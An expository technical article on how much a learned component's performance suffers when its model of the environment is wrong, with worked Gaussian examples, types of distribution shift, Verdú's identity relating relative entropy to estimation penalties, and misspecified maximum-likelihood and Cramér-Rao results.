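# How much a learned component loses when its model of the environment is wrong

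## What is measured when a component's model of its environment is wrong

A learned component is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from data, or from optimisation against a description of its surroundings, instead of from rules written by an engineer. Examples include spam filters, robot control policies, and the channel estimators in phones, which work out how the radio path has distorted the incoming signal. Each has a model of its environment that is at best approximately right. Statisticians, communication engineers and machine-learning researchers have all studied how much the error reduces performance, largely in separate literatures and with different terms.

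Sometimes the model is explicit. A Bayesian estimator has a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before any observation. A decoder has a channel law, which gives the probability of each received signal for each transmitted one, and a control policy may rely on a simulator. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a radio receiver that computes its channel estimates using an assumed covariance matrix, which describes how much the channel's coefficients vary and how they vary together. As the user moves, the true covariance drifts from the assumed one, and both the channel estimates and the decoding get worse.

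In other components the model is only implicit in the training data. The neural channel estimator in *Cognitive Digital Twins for Self-Aware Channel Estimation* (2026) maps a rough measurement at a few known pilot symbols to an estimate of the whole channel. Offline training minimises the network's average error only over channels from a training distribution, and in that sense the distribution is its model of the radio environment.

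Let Q denote the assumed model, explicit or implicit, and P the true environment in which the component works. (Many papers use the letters the other way round.)

### Promised, matched and actual performance

Promised performance is what the component would achieve if its model Q were true. Actual performance is what it achieves in the true environment P. The matched optimum is the best performance that a designer who knew P could achieve in P. The mismatch penalty is the gap between the matched optimum and actual performance. The shortfall is the gap between promised and actual performance, and it includes any change in how difficult the environment is.

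People often quote a shortfall as if it were a mismatch penalty. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis risk score, used at hundreds of American hospitals, that did "substantially worse" in practice than its vendor had claimed. That difference is a shortfall, and it doesn't show whether any other score could have done better on the same patients.

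The mismatch penalty has several names in the literature on estimation. Verdú (2009), in *Mismatched estimation and relative entropy*, and Ma, Baron and Beirami (2015), in *Mismatched Estimation in Large Linear Systems*, call it excess mean square error. Fozunbal (2010), in *On Regret of Parametric Mismatch in Minimum Mean Square Error Estimation*, calls it regret. *Mutual Information, Relative Entropy and Estimation Error in Semi-martingale Channels* (2017) calls it the "penalty of mismatch". In all four papers, the term means the error of the estimator built for Q minus the error of the estimator built for P, both averaged over P. This penalty is never negative, because the estimator built for P has the lowest possible error averaged over P, whereas the shortfall can have either sign.

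### A Gaussian example

Take a Gaussian signal with mean zero and variance 4, and an observation equal to the signal plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A linear estimator multiplies the observation by some number c. Its error has two parts, the fraction 1 − c of the signal that it throws away and the fraction c of the noise that it lets through, so for signal variance σ² the mean squared error is

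(1 − c)²σ² + c².

The best multiplier is c = σ²/(σ² + 1), and for Gaussian signals no nonlinear estimator does better. Suppose the designer believed the signal variance was 1 and so chose c = 0.5.

| Figure | Multiplier c | Signal variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised performance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Matched optimum | 0.8 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Actual performance | 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
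| Raw observation, no prior | 1 | 4 | 1.00 |

The error is 0.75 higher than the designer promised. Of this, 0.30 comes from the harder environment, because a signal that varies more is harder to estimate. Even a designer with perfect knowledge would have seen the error rise from 0.50 to 0.80. The other 0.45 is the mismatch penalty. Fozunbal shows that this penalty equals the mean squared difference between the designer's estimate and the optimal one, because the error of the optimal estimate is uncorrelated with every function of the observation. Here the two estimates' multipliers differ by 0.3 and the observation has variance 5, so the identity also gives 0.3² × 5 = 0.45.

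In the last row of the table, the wrong prior is worse than no prior, because using the raw observation would give an error of 1.00. Whether this happens depends on how wrong the prior is. With c = 0.5 the error is (σ² + 1)/4, which stays below 1 until the true signal variance reaches 3. The error grows without limit as the variance increases further, while the matched optimum never exceeds 1.

If the mistake is reversed, so that the designer assumes variance 4 when the true variance is 1, the predicted error is 0.80, the actual error is 0.68 and the matched optimum is 0.50. The component does better than predicted, but its error is still 0.18 above the optimum. Anyone who checked only for results worse than predicted would miss this penalty.

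Often nobody can monitor the error, because it depends on a signal that the receiver never observes. *Cognitive Digital Twins* calls it "silent degradation" when a channel estimator's error rises far above its reference level without any sign the receiver can observe.

### The same figures on real data

No formula gives the matched optimum for a network that classifies photographs, so researchers must estimate it by experiment. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with distribution shifts from real use, describes the options. The usual one is to test the network on held-out data from its training distribution and compare the result with its score in the new environment. This takes little work, but it measures the shortfall rather than the loss relative to the matched optimum.

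In one of the datasets, the task is to locate wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Farmers plant more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder for any detector to separate. To isolate the effect of the shift from this difference in difficulty, one should train a second network on North American images and test both networks on North American images. There are rarely enough labelled images for that, so where it can, *WILDS* trains the second network on a mixture of both sources instead. On the wheat test images, that network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for the network trained only on European images. The second network has to fit both environments and may be less accurate than one trained only on North American images, so the gap between the two networks is more likely to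 understate the mismatch penalty than to overstate it.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution Q(x, y) of inputs x and outputs y. This distribution factors as Q(x)Q(y|x) or as Q(y)Q(x|y), so one can classify shifts by the factor that changes. Researchers have used the names for these shifts inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that the definitions contradict each other on whether the relation of class to input stays the same. The definitions below are the ones in common use now.

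Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of output to input does not, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, a program that learned to name garden birds from summer photographs might be used in winter. The winter photographs contain snow, but the correct label for a picture of a robin is still "robin".

Label shift, or prior probability shift, changes how common each output is but not the distribution of inputs for a given output, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). In an influenza epidemic, more of a doctor's patients have influenza, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. The correct prediction from a given input still changes. If 80% of patients with influenza and 20% of the others have a fever, an increase in influenza from 10% of patients to 40% raises the probability that a feverish patient has it from 31% to 73%. The Gaussian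 example is also a label shift, with a continuous label. The distribution of the signal changed, the noise did not, and the correct multiplier rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

Concept shift changes the relation of output to input, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). In the pure case, P(x) = Q(x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can arise where classes are relative to some frame of reference. For example, suppose a post office sorts parcels into standard and heavy, then lowers the limit from five kilograms to three. The parcels are the same, but some of the labels are now wrong. Label shift also alters P(y|x), but it does not count as concept shift here. The relation need not be a fixed rule. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats it as a probability distribution over outputs at each input, which allows for noisy labels and unrecorded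 causes.

The kind of shift does not determine how much of the shortfall is mismatch penalty. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example of covariate shift in which the inputs form two clusters, around −2 and 2, and the class switches in a narrow zone around 0. In use, the clusters sit at −1 and 1. More inputs now land in the ambiguous zone, so the error rate rises, but the best place for the boundary is still 0. A classifier with its boundary there has a shortfall but no mismatch penalty. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the opposite extreme in a footnote, a task with two classes whose probabilities swap. If the labels are free of noise, a perfect classifier goes from always right to always wrong while the task stays exactly as easy, so the whole shortfall is penalty. No method can guard against such changes in general, which is why *Binary Quantification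 and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind.

Real shifts tend to change both the inputs and the relation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined shifts were rare and considered them impossible to solve. Cai and colleagues take the opposite view of how common they are, and offer a way to divide up the shortfall. They construct a shared population of inputs, with weight proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where an input is common both in training and in use. They then split the shortfall exactly into three changes in loss: from the training inputs to the shared inputs under the old relation, from the old relation to the new one on the shared inputs, and from the shared inputs to those met in use under the new relation.

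The running example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It is trained on census data from West Virginia, and its accuracy falls from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. If the loss comes mainly from groups that were already hard to predict and are more common in Maryland, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If it comes from a different relation between demographics and employment, someone has to collect new labels or find better variables. If it comes from groups that West Virginia hardly has, someone should survey those groups in Maryland. Separating these causes helps in choosing a repair, but the calculation leaves out the matched optimum, so people whose employment no model could predict would count towards the damage from changed inputs.

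### A family too poor to contain the truth

In the Gaussian example, the family of Gaussian signals of every possible variance includes the true one, which has variance 4, and enough observations from the true environment would have led the designer to it. Misspecification is a different fault, in which no choice of parameters makes the model correct. It can occur even when the environment is the same in training and use.

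If the signal still has variance 4 but takes only the values −2 and 2, with equal probability, the best linear estimator doesn't change. Its formula uses only variances, so the multiplier is still 0.8 and the error is still 0.80. The optimal estimator is now the nonlinear function 2 tanh(2y), which pushes each observation y towards −2 or 2 and has an error of about 0.27. A designer who fits a Gaussian model gets an error of 0.80 even with unlimited data from the true environment, because the best Gaussian parameters still give the wrong distribution.

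Both faults can occur together. The estimator with c = 0.5 also has an error of 1.25 on this two-valued signal, so its mismatch penalty is about 0.98. New data would remove the 0.45 that comes from the wrong variance. The remaining 0.53 comes from the Gaussian family, and only a richer family would remove it.

### Four distances between distributions

Results about wrong models usually express the loss through a measure of how far apart P and Q are. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects the definitions of ten such measures and the inequalities between them. Four of these measures recur in work on mismatch. The formulas are for discrete outcomes. For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

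- Relative entropy: D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]. It is sensitive to outcomes that happen under P and are very improbable under Q, and it is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows.
- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much probability has moved, whether it has moved a hair's breadth or a mile.
- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(P||Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]²/Q(x). It reacts to the same outcomes as relative entropy but far more violently, because the ratio of P to Q enters directly and not through its logarithm.
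- Wasserstein distance: W(P, Q) = the smallest possible average distance between x and x′, over all ways of pairing draws x from P with draws x′ from Q. It depends on how far probability has to travel, in the units of x.

Relative entropy and chi-squared divergence depend on the order of P and Q, and Gibbs and Su warn that authors differ on which order to use for chi-squared. Relative entropy also adds up over independent observations, so its value for ten independent samples is ten times its value for one.

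Either total variation or Wasserstein distance can go to zero while the other stays constant. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1 with the uniform density. As n grows, the density oscillates faster and probability has to move a shorter distance to make it uniform, so the Wasserstein distance, 1/(2πn), goes to zero. The total variation is 1/π, about 0.32, for every n. Gibbs and Su give an example of the reverse, in which a quantity is always 0 under one distribution and, under the other, equals n with probability 1/n and is otherwise 0. The total variation is 1/n, which goes to zero, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 for every n.

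For the signal in the Gaussian example, with true variance 4 and assumed variance 1, the values are as follows.

| Distance | From P to Q | With P and Q exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy (nats) | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Total variation | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Chi-squared divergence | infinite | 0.51 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The chi-squared divergence is infinite because the tails of the narrow Gaussian fall off so much faster than those of the wide one. A bound proportional to it would allow any loss, although the mismatch penalty here is 0.45. A finite distance doesn't determine the penalty by itself either, because none of the four distances depends on what the component observes. If the noise variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the observation nearly determines the signal and the prior hardly matters. The penalty then falls from 0.45 to about 0.0002, while every entry in the table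 stays the same.

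## The cost of estimating with a wrong prior

In the Gaussian example, where the loss is squared error, none of the four distances determines the mismatch penalty. With logarithmic loss (log loss), the penalty is exactly the relative entropy. Log loss applies to components that output probabilities, such as weather forecasting models and language models. If a component gives probability Q(x) to the outcome x that occurs, its loss is −ln Q(x). The loss is close to zero if that probability was close to 1, and infinite if it was 0.

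The expected loss in the true environment is

−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

= H(P) + D(P||Q).

A forecaster who uses the true distribution P has an expected log loss of H(P), the entropy of P. One who uses Q instead has an expected loss of H(P) + D(P||Q), where the relative entropy D(P||Q) is the penalty for using the wrong distribution. Relative entropy is never negative, so no forecast has an expected loss below H(P).

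Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always gives rain a 10% chance. The forecaster expects an average log loss of 0.325 nats a day but actually loses 1.204. A forecaster who knew the true rate would lose 0.693, so the penalty for the wrong prior is 0.511. Now suppose it rains on 10% of days and the forecaster always says 50%. The forecaster loses 0.693, exactly as expected, but one who knew the true rate would lose 0.325, so the penalty is 0.368.

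### Verdú's identity

For squared error there is a similar result, but it gives only the total penalty over all noise levels. Let the observation be

Y = √g X + N,

where X is the signal, N is independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and g is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), here simply the factor that multiplies the signal's power. The Gaussian example has g = 1. Let e(g) be the mismatch penalty in mean squared error at SNR g. Verdú proved that

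D(P||Q) = ½ ∫₀^∞ e(g) dg.

Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2012), in *The Interplay Between Information and Estimation Measures*, set out the relation behind this identity, which they had found in 2004. It connects the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) to the mutual information I(X;Y), the average amount in nats that the observation reveals about the signal. For any prior, the mutual information at SNR s is

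I(X;Y) = ½ ∫₀^s mmse(g) dg.

A small increase in SNR therefore reveals more when the signal is still uncertain. Verdú's identity follows from this "I-MMSE" relation in four steps.

1. Let W_x be the distribution of Y when the signal has the value x, and let P_Y and Q_Y be the distributions of Y under the two priors. The mutual information under P is the average of D(W_x||P_Y) over signals x from P.
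2. If Q_Y replaces P_Y in that average, the result is half the integral of the error of the estimator built for Q. To see this, apply the I-MMSE relation to a prior that mixes Q with a small fraction ε of P. Both sides of the relation are minima, since the mutual information is the smallest average of D(W_x||R) over all distributions R, and the MMSE is the smallest error over all estimators. Near a minimum, a slight change in R or in the estimator has no first-order effect. To first order, then, the mixture only changes which signals enter the averages, while Q_Y and the estimator built for Q stay as they were. Because the relation holds for every ε, the contributions from P on the two sides must be equal.
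3. The average of D(W_x||Q_Y) is larger than the average of D(W_x||P_Y) by exactly D(P_Y||Q_Y), because the logarithm splits in the same way as for log loss. Subtracting the I-MMSE relation for P gives D(P_Y||Q_Y) = ½ ∫₀^s e(g) dg.
4. As s grows, the noise becomes negligible, the observation determines the signal, and D(P_Y||Q_Y) tends to D(P||Q).

For signals with discrete values, *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (Aharoni and Pfister, 2026) shows that the full log loss of Q, −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), is half the squared error of the estimator built for Q, integrated over all SNRs. The entropy H(P) is likewise half the integrated MMSE. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Verdú's identity.

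### The Gaussian example at every noise level

With true variance 4 and assumed variance 1, the multipliers on the rescaled observation X + N/√g are 4g/(1 + 4g) for the matched estimator and g/(1 + g) for the designer's. They differ by 3g/[(1 + 4g)(1 + g)], and the rescaled observation has variance (1 + 4g)/g. The penalty is the squared difference times this variance:

e(g) = 9g/[(1 + 4g)(1 + g)²] = 3/(1 + g)² + 1/(1 + g) − 4/(1 + 4g).

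At g = 1 this is 0.45, as before. Its integral over g from zero to infinity is 3 − ln 4, half of which is 0.807 nats. The standard formula for the relative entropy between two zero-mean Gaussians gives the same value, ½(4 − 1 − ln 4).

| SNR g | Penalty e(g) | Half the integral up to g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.726 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.292 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.706 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.796 |
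| no limit | 0 | 0.807 |

The penalty for using the wrong prior is small at both ends of the table. Both estimators stay close to the mean, which the designer has right, when noise is much stronger than the signal, and both follow the observation when there is hardly any noise. The penalty is largest in between, at an SNR of about 0.3.

An engineer usually works at one SNR, and the identity doesn't give the penalty at a single SNR. Suppose an attenuator cuts the signal's amplitude by a factor of ten, so that the true variance is 0.04 and the assumed variance is 0.01, while the noise stays the same. Rescaling doesn't change relative entropy, so D(P||Q) is still 0.807 nats. But the penalty at g = 1 falls from 0.45 to less than 0.001, partly because the signal is now so small.

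The relative entropy can be infinite even when the penalty is modest at every SNR. This happens with the two-valued signal of ±2 and a Gaussian prior of the correct variance, because a continuous prior gives zero probability to any exact value. The penalty is about 0.53 at g = 1 and about 0.01 at g = 100. It falls roughly as 1/g, so its integral over g diverges.

The identity implies that the average penalty over SNRs from 0 to g is at most 2D(P||Q)/g. It also implies that the set of SNRs where the penalty exceeds v has total length at most 2D(P||Q)/v. In the Gaussian example, this bound is 3.2 for a penalty above 0.5, and the actual length is about 0.8.

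The results above are averages over signals and noise. *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2011) compares the log-likelihood ratio of the observation under P and Q in a single run with half the accumulated difference between the two estimators' squared errors. These two quantities have the same average, but in any one run they differ by a random amount with mean zero and variance 2D(P_Y||Q_Y). In the Gaussian example, over all SNRs, the standard deviation of this difference is 1.27 nats, which is larger than the quantities' shared average of 0.807 nats.

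### Too narrow and too wide

Exchanging P and Q changes the penalty. If the designer assumes variance 4 and the truth is 1, the penalty is 9g/[(1 + 4g)²(1 + g)]. Half the integral of this penalty over g is 0.318 nats, the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the assumed one. At g = 1 the penalty is 0.18, compared with 0.45 when the designer assumes 1 and the truth is 4. At every SNR above zero, the prior that is too narrow gives the larger penalty, by a factor of (1 + 4g)/(1 + g), which rises from 1 towards 4 as g increases.

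However, this comparison changes both the environment and the mistake, while a designer choosing a prior wants to know which mistake is worse in a single environment. If the true variance is 4 and g = 1, the penalty is 0.45 for assuming a variance of 1 and 0.10 for assuming 16. A prior that is far too wide does limited harm here because, in the extreme, the estimator returns the raw observation, with a penalty of 0.20. If the prior is far too narrow, the estimator in the extreme ignores the observation, and the penalty is 3.2.

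At low SNR the order reverses, and the wide prior gives the larger loss. With the same true variance and g = 0.1, the loss is 0.53 when the assumed variance is 1 and 1.52 when it is 16, because the wide prior lets more noise into the estimate. If two assumed variances are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions, their losses are equal where the signal and noise have equal power in the observation, here at g = 0.25. The usual advice to choose the wider prior when in doubt is therefore sound only where the signal is stronger than the noise. Summed over all SNRs, the narrow prior still gives the larger loss, at 0.807 nats against 0.318.

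### Photon counts

The identity is not peculiar to Gaussian noise, although a different kind of noise needs a different loss. Atar and Weissman (2012), in *Mutual Information, Relative Entropy, and Estimation in the Poisson Channel*, study an observation that is a count, with a Poisson distribution of mean gX for a signal X that is never negative. This is the standard model of an optical receiver that counts photons. They measure the loss of an estimate x̂ by

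ℓ(x, x̂) = x ln(x/x̂) − x + x̂.

With this loss, D(P||Q) is the integral of the penalty over all g, without the factor of one half. The theorem requires both priors to lie between two positive constants.

The loss shares the two properties of squared error that the argument uses. The posterior mean, which is the average of the signal given the observation, is still the best estimate, and the penalty for a wrong prior is still the average loss between the matched and mismatched estimates. Unlike squared error, this loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Estimating 2 when the truth is 4 gives a loss of 0.77, while estimating 4 when the truth is 2 gives 0.61. Estimating zero for any positive signal gives an infinite loss.

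### Estimates that improve with time

Many components estimate a signal continuously, using only what they have received so far. *Mutual Information, Relative Entropy and Estimation Error in Semi-martingale Channels* restates a result by Weissman for such causal filters in Gaussian noise. At a single SNR g, the squared-error penalty accumulated over the running time is 2/g times the relative entropy between the distributions that P and Q imply for the whole received signal. The result also holds when the transmitter adapts to what the receiver has seen. The paper extends it to a much wider family of noise processes, with a loss function suited to each.

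Suppose the signal in the Gaussian example is a constant that the filter observes indefinitely at g = 1. After time t the filter has as much information as one observation at SNR t, so its penalty is e(t). The integral over noise levels becomes an integral over time, and the filter's total penalty over unlimited time is 2D(P||Q), or 1.61. It incurs 0.58 of this in the first unit of time, and by time 10 the penalty has fallen to 0.018 per unit of time. If the signal keeps changing, the relative entropy can keep growing and the penalty need not approach zero.

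*Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (Gorle and Weissman, 2026) extends this to channels that have no SNR to vary. A discrete memoryless channel turns each input symbol into an output symbol with fixed probabilities, for example by flipping each bit with probability 0.1. The receiver observes one fixed input through the channel repeatedly. The number of observations follows a Poisson distribution, so its mean can vary continuously. The receiver predicts the next observation and is scored by log loss. The penalty for using the wrong prior, integrated over the mean number of observations, equals the relative entropy between the true and assumed distributions of the observations.

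If only the prior is wrong, this total cannot exceed D(P||Q), as long as the prior does not rule out an input that can occur. For example, a receiver that gave the true input a prior probability of 1% will lose at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, over any number of observations.

A wrong model of the channel is different, because more data may not correct it. If the channel flips one bit in ten and the receiver assumes two in ten, the receiver soon identifies the input but keeps losing 0.037 nats per prediction. Gorle and Weissman find the same effect with images. An estimator that had identified the true photograph still predicted new noisy pixels badly because its noise model was wrong.

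Two errors can also cancel. In another example, the two inputs are equally likely and the receiver's model swaps the channel's behaviour for them. The receiver predicts each next observation as well as possible, yet becomes ever more certain of the wrong input. Testing only its predictions would not reveal the large penalty in its decisions about the input.

Verdú's identity allows for a wrong prior but not a wrong channel, as Merhav (2009) points out in *Optimum Estimation via Gradients of Partition Functions and Information Measures*. Merhav gives an exact formula for the squared error when both are wrong, but it requires both posterior means and does not reduce to a distance between P and Q. Fozunbal bounds the penalty for small errors in the channel's gain (the factor by which it scales the signal) by a constant times the square of the error. In the Gaussian example, the penalty is 0.011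 when the assumed gain is 10% too high and 0.040 when it is 20% too high. If a receiver can estimate the gain from past outputs as accurately as statistical theory allows, the bound on its expected penalty falls in inverse proportion to the number of outputs.

### Many unknowns at once

A receiver that separates the signals of many users has to estimate many unknowns from observations that mix them. Ma and colleagues study systems in which the number of measurements is a fixed multiple δ of the number of unknowns, and both are very large. Each unknown then behaves as if the receiver had observed it alone, but in noise of a higher variance:

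effective noise = measurement noise + (mean squared error)/δ.

The second term is interference from errors in the other unknowns. A wrong prior increases those errors, which raises the effective noise and increases the errors further. For small mismatches, this feedback multiplies the single-signal penalty by δ/(δ − α), where α is the rate at which the mismatched estimator's error rises with the noise variance.

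In one example from Ma and colleagues, each unknown is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, there is one measurement for every five unknowns, and the measurement noise has variance 0.03. Assuming a probability of 0.2 raises the effective noise from 0.34 to about 0.40 and the error by 0.012 per unknown, nearly a fifth of the error with the correct prior. The simple multiplier is off by 10% when the assumed probability is 0.2, but by only 0.13% when it is 0.11. Ma and colleagues call their result a claim rather than a theorem because it rests on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full proof.

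### Trained networks

In all these results for squared error, the component computes the exact posterior mean for some prior Q, and in Verdú's identity it uses the same Q at every SNR. A network that minimises squared error on examples from Q would compute this posterior mean if it had unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimisation. A real network only approximates it, and usually nobody can write down the Q behind its data. Many networks can't exactly match the posterior mean for any prior. For example, networks of rectified linear units, a common type, compute functions made of straight pieces joined at kinks, whereas a posterior mean in Gaussian noise is always smooth.

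Aharoni and Pfister met this problem with diffusion models, which generate text or images by removing noise step by step. Their version of the identity requires the network's outputs at different noise levels to be consistent with one joint distribution. Their training does not enforce this, so they treat the resulting figure as a surrogate for the log loss. With exact posteriors, the figure would be the same for every type of noise. On a standard text benchmark, however, they got 1.42 bits per character from a network trained to restore hidden characters, 1.51 from one trained to correct random substitutions and 2.09 from one trained on Gaussian noise. On artificial data whose entropy they could calculate, the Gaussian figure was too high, and the gap widened as the alphabet grew from 8 to 512 symbols.

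Fozunbal's identity applies to any network, so the penalty is the mean squared difference, under P, between the network's output and the posterior mean for P. The square root of this penalty is at most the sum of the root-mean-square difference between the network's output and the posterior mean for Q and the root-mean-square difference between the posterior means for Q and P. Verdú's identity covers only the difference between the posterior means.

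Training reduces the network's distance from the posterior mean for Q only on average over Q, but the penalty depends on the average over P. In the Gaussian example at g = 1, only 0.3% of training observations lie more than three training standard deviations from zero, compared with about 6% of observations in use. The training data hardly constrain the network's output for observations that far from zero.

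## Fitting a family of models that does not contain the truth

When a family of models is misspecified, as the Gaussian family was for the signal that takes only the values −2 and 2, more data cannot make the fit correct. Statisticians have worked out which member of such a family the fit converges to, how much the fit varies between samples, and what happens when the distribution of inputs later changes.

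### The closest member of the family

Take a family of distributions Q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a family, picks the θ with the highest average of ln Q_θ(x) over the observations. As the number of observations from P grows, that average approaches

Σ P(x) ln Q_θ(x) = −H(P) − D(P||Q_θ),

which is the formula for expected log loss with its sign reversed. The entropy H(P) does not depend on θ, so the fit approaches the θ with the smallest relative entropy D(P||Q_θ). Statisticians call this value the pseudo-true parameter, written θ* here. The relative entropy that remains at θ* is a penalty in log loss that no amount of data removes.

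The standard reference for this result is White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Huber, who proved in 1967 that the fit converges, and to Akaike, who pointed out in 1972 that the limit minimises relative entropy. The proof requires, among other conditions, that only one member of the family be closest to the truth. Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, notes that some forms of misspecification prevent convergence even to the best approximation.

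The limit may or may not be what the designer wanted. For the signal of ±2, the closest Gaussian has the correct mean, 0, and the correct variance, 4. In an example from Fortunati and colleagues, the data are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², but every model in the family has mean zero. The fitted variance then tends to σ² + μ². If σ² = 4 and μ = 1, more data bring the estimate closer to 5, not to the true variance of 4.

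*Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for maximizing a wrong likelihood to still recover the right parameters of the mean. For example, least squares is maximum likelihood for Gaussian noise, but it also recovers the right regression coefficients under other noise of finite variance, as long as the assumed formula for the mean is right.

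### Why ordinary standard errors are wrong

The fit from a finite sample scatters around θ*. To find by how much, let the score u(x, θ) be the derivative of ln Q_θ(x) with respect to θ. With a single parameter, the argument has three steps.

1. The fit is at the top of the likelihood, so the average score over the sample is zero there. For the same reason, the expected score under P is zero at θ*.
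2. Near θ*, the average score is roughly a straight line in θ with slope −A, where A is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, −E_P[∂u/∂θ]. The fit therefore misses θ* by about 1/A times the sample average of u(x, θ*).
3. That sample average has mean zero and variance B/n, where B = E_P[u(x, θ*)²] and n is the number of observations. The variance of the fit is therefore about B/(nA²).

With several parameters, A and B are matrices and the covariance is A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, the "sandwich" covariance, with B between two copies of A⁻¹.

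If Q_θ* is the true distribution, A and B are equal. The probabilities in Q_θ sum to 1 for every θ, and differentiating that sum twice shows that the expected curvature equals the expected squared score when both expectations are over Q_θ. The variance then simplifies to 1/(nA), which is used to compute ordinary standard errors. When the family is misspecified, the expectations are over P, which is outside the family, so A and B generally differ.

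The ordinary formula for the sampling variance of a fit can give a value that is too small or too large. When a zero-mean Gaussian is fitted to data, the formula gives the estimate of σ² a sampling variance of 2σ⁴/n. If the data follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the true value is 5σ⁴/n, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of 1.58. For the signal of ±2, every squared observation is 4, so the estimate is exactly right after one observation, but the formula still gives it a variance of 32/n.

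The repair does not require knowing P, because sample averages at the fitted θ estimate both A and B. White also used differences between the two estimates to test for misspecification. But the sandwich measures scatter around θ*, which may not be the quantity of interest. In the example with the wrong mean, the corrected interval narrows around 5 as the sample grows, although the true variance is 4.

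### The misspecified Cramér-Rao bound

For a correct model, the Cramér-Rao bound is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. Vuong extended it to wrong models in 1986, and Richmond and Horowitz later derived the extension differently. This misspecified bound is the sandwich covariance, which maximum likelihood attains in large samples.

The bound applies to the squared distance from θ*. If the parameter means the same thing in both models, one can add the squared gap between θ* and the true value to get a bound on the actual error. In the example with the wrong mean, this gives

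(2σ⁴ + 4σ²μ²)/n + μ⁴ = 48/n + 1.

With 100 observations the bound is 1.48, compared with 0.32 for a correct model. With 10,000 observations the figures are 1.005 and 0.003.

Even when θ* is the right answer, the loss of precision can be large. Another example from Fortunati and colleagues estimates the power of correlated Gaussian samples with a model that ignores the correlation. The estimate converges to the true power. But if neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically with distance, their formulas imply a variance about 9.5 times the lowest possible for long vectors. (The accompanying text has the order of the two bounds backwards.)

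The misspecified bound does not apply to every estimator whose average is θ*, though engineers have often used it that way. Khatib, Harel and colleagues (2026) give a simple counterexample in *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound*. N noisy measurements have the same unknown mean. In the model, every measurement has noise variance σ², but the first actually has a much smaller variance ε. Maximum likelihood takes the plain average, whose variance equals the misspecified bound, [ε + (N − 1)σ²]/N². With ten measurements, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.090. An estimator that uses only the first measurement is also unbiased, and its variance is 0.01, well below the bound.

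The revised theorem of Khatib and colleagues adds a condition on how the estimator's error varies with the score of the assumed model. The first measurement alone, used as an estimator, fails this condition. The bound therefore applies to estimators tied to the assumed model, and an estimator based on a better model may have a lower error than the bound. *On Parametric Misspecified Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound* (Tang, LaMountain and colleagues, 2023) derives a version for parameters that have a prior, with explicit formulas for linear Gaussian systems.

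### When the inputs move

A component that predicts an output y from an input x needs a model only of the relation between them, Q_θ(y|x). Its penalty in log loss is then an average over inputs:

Σ P(x) D(P(y|x)||Q_θ(y|x)).

If some θ gives the true relation at every input, every term is zero at that θ, so it is best for any distribution of inputs. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives this argument and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). If no θ gives the true relation, reducing the errors at some inputs means larger errors at others. The best compromise depends on where the inputs lie, so covariate shift changes which θ is best.

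Suppose that y = x² exactly, and that a designer fits a straight line by least squares to inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. If the inputs then move to the interval from 1 to 2, the error of the same line is

∫₁² (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 241/180 ≈ 1.339,

which is 241 times as much. A line refitted to the new inputs, 3x − 13/6, again has an error of 1/180.

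A designer who knew the relation would use x² and make no error on either interval, so the whole 1.339 is mismatch penalty. A line refitted to the new inputs would still have an error of 1/180, and the remaining 4/3 is the mean squared gap between the old line and the refitted one. The old line's error on the original inputs is also 1/180, so testing it there would not reveal the larger error.

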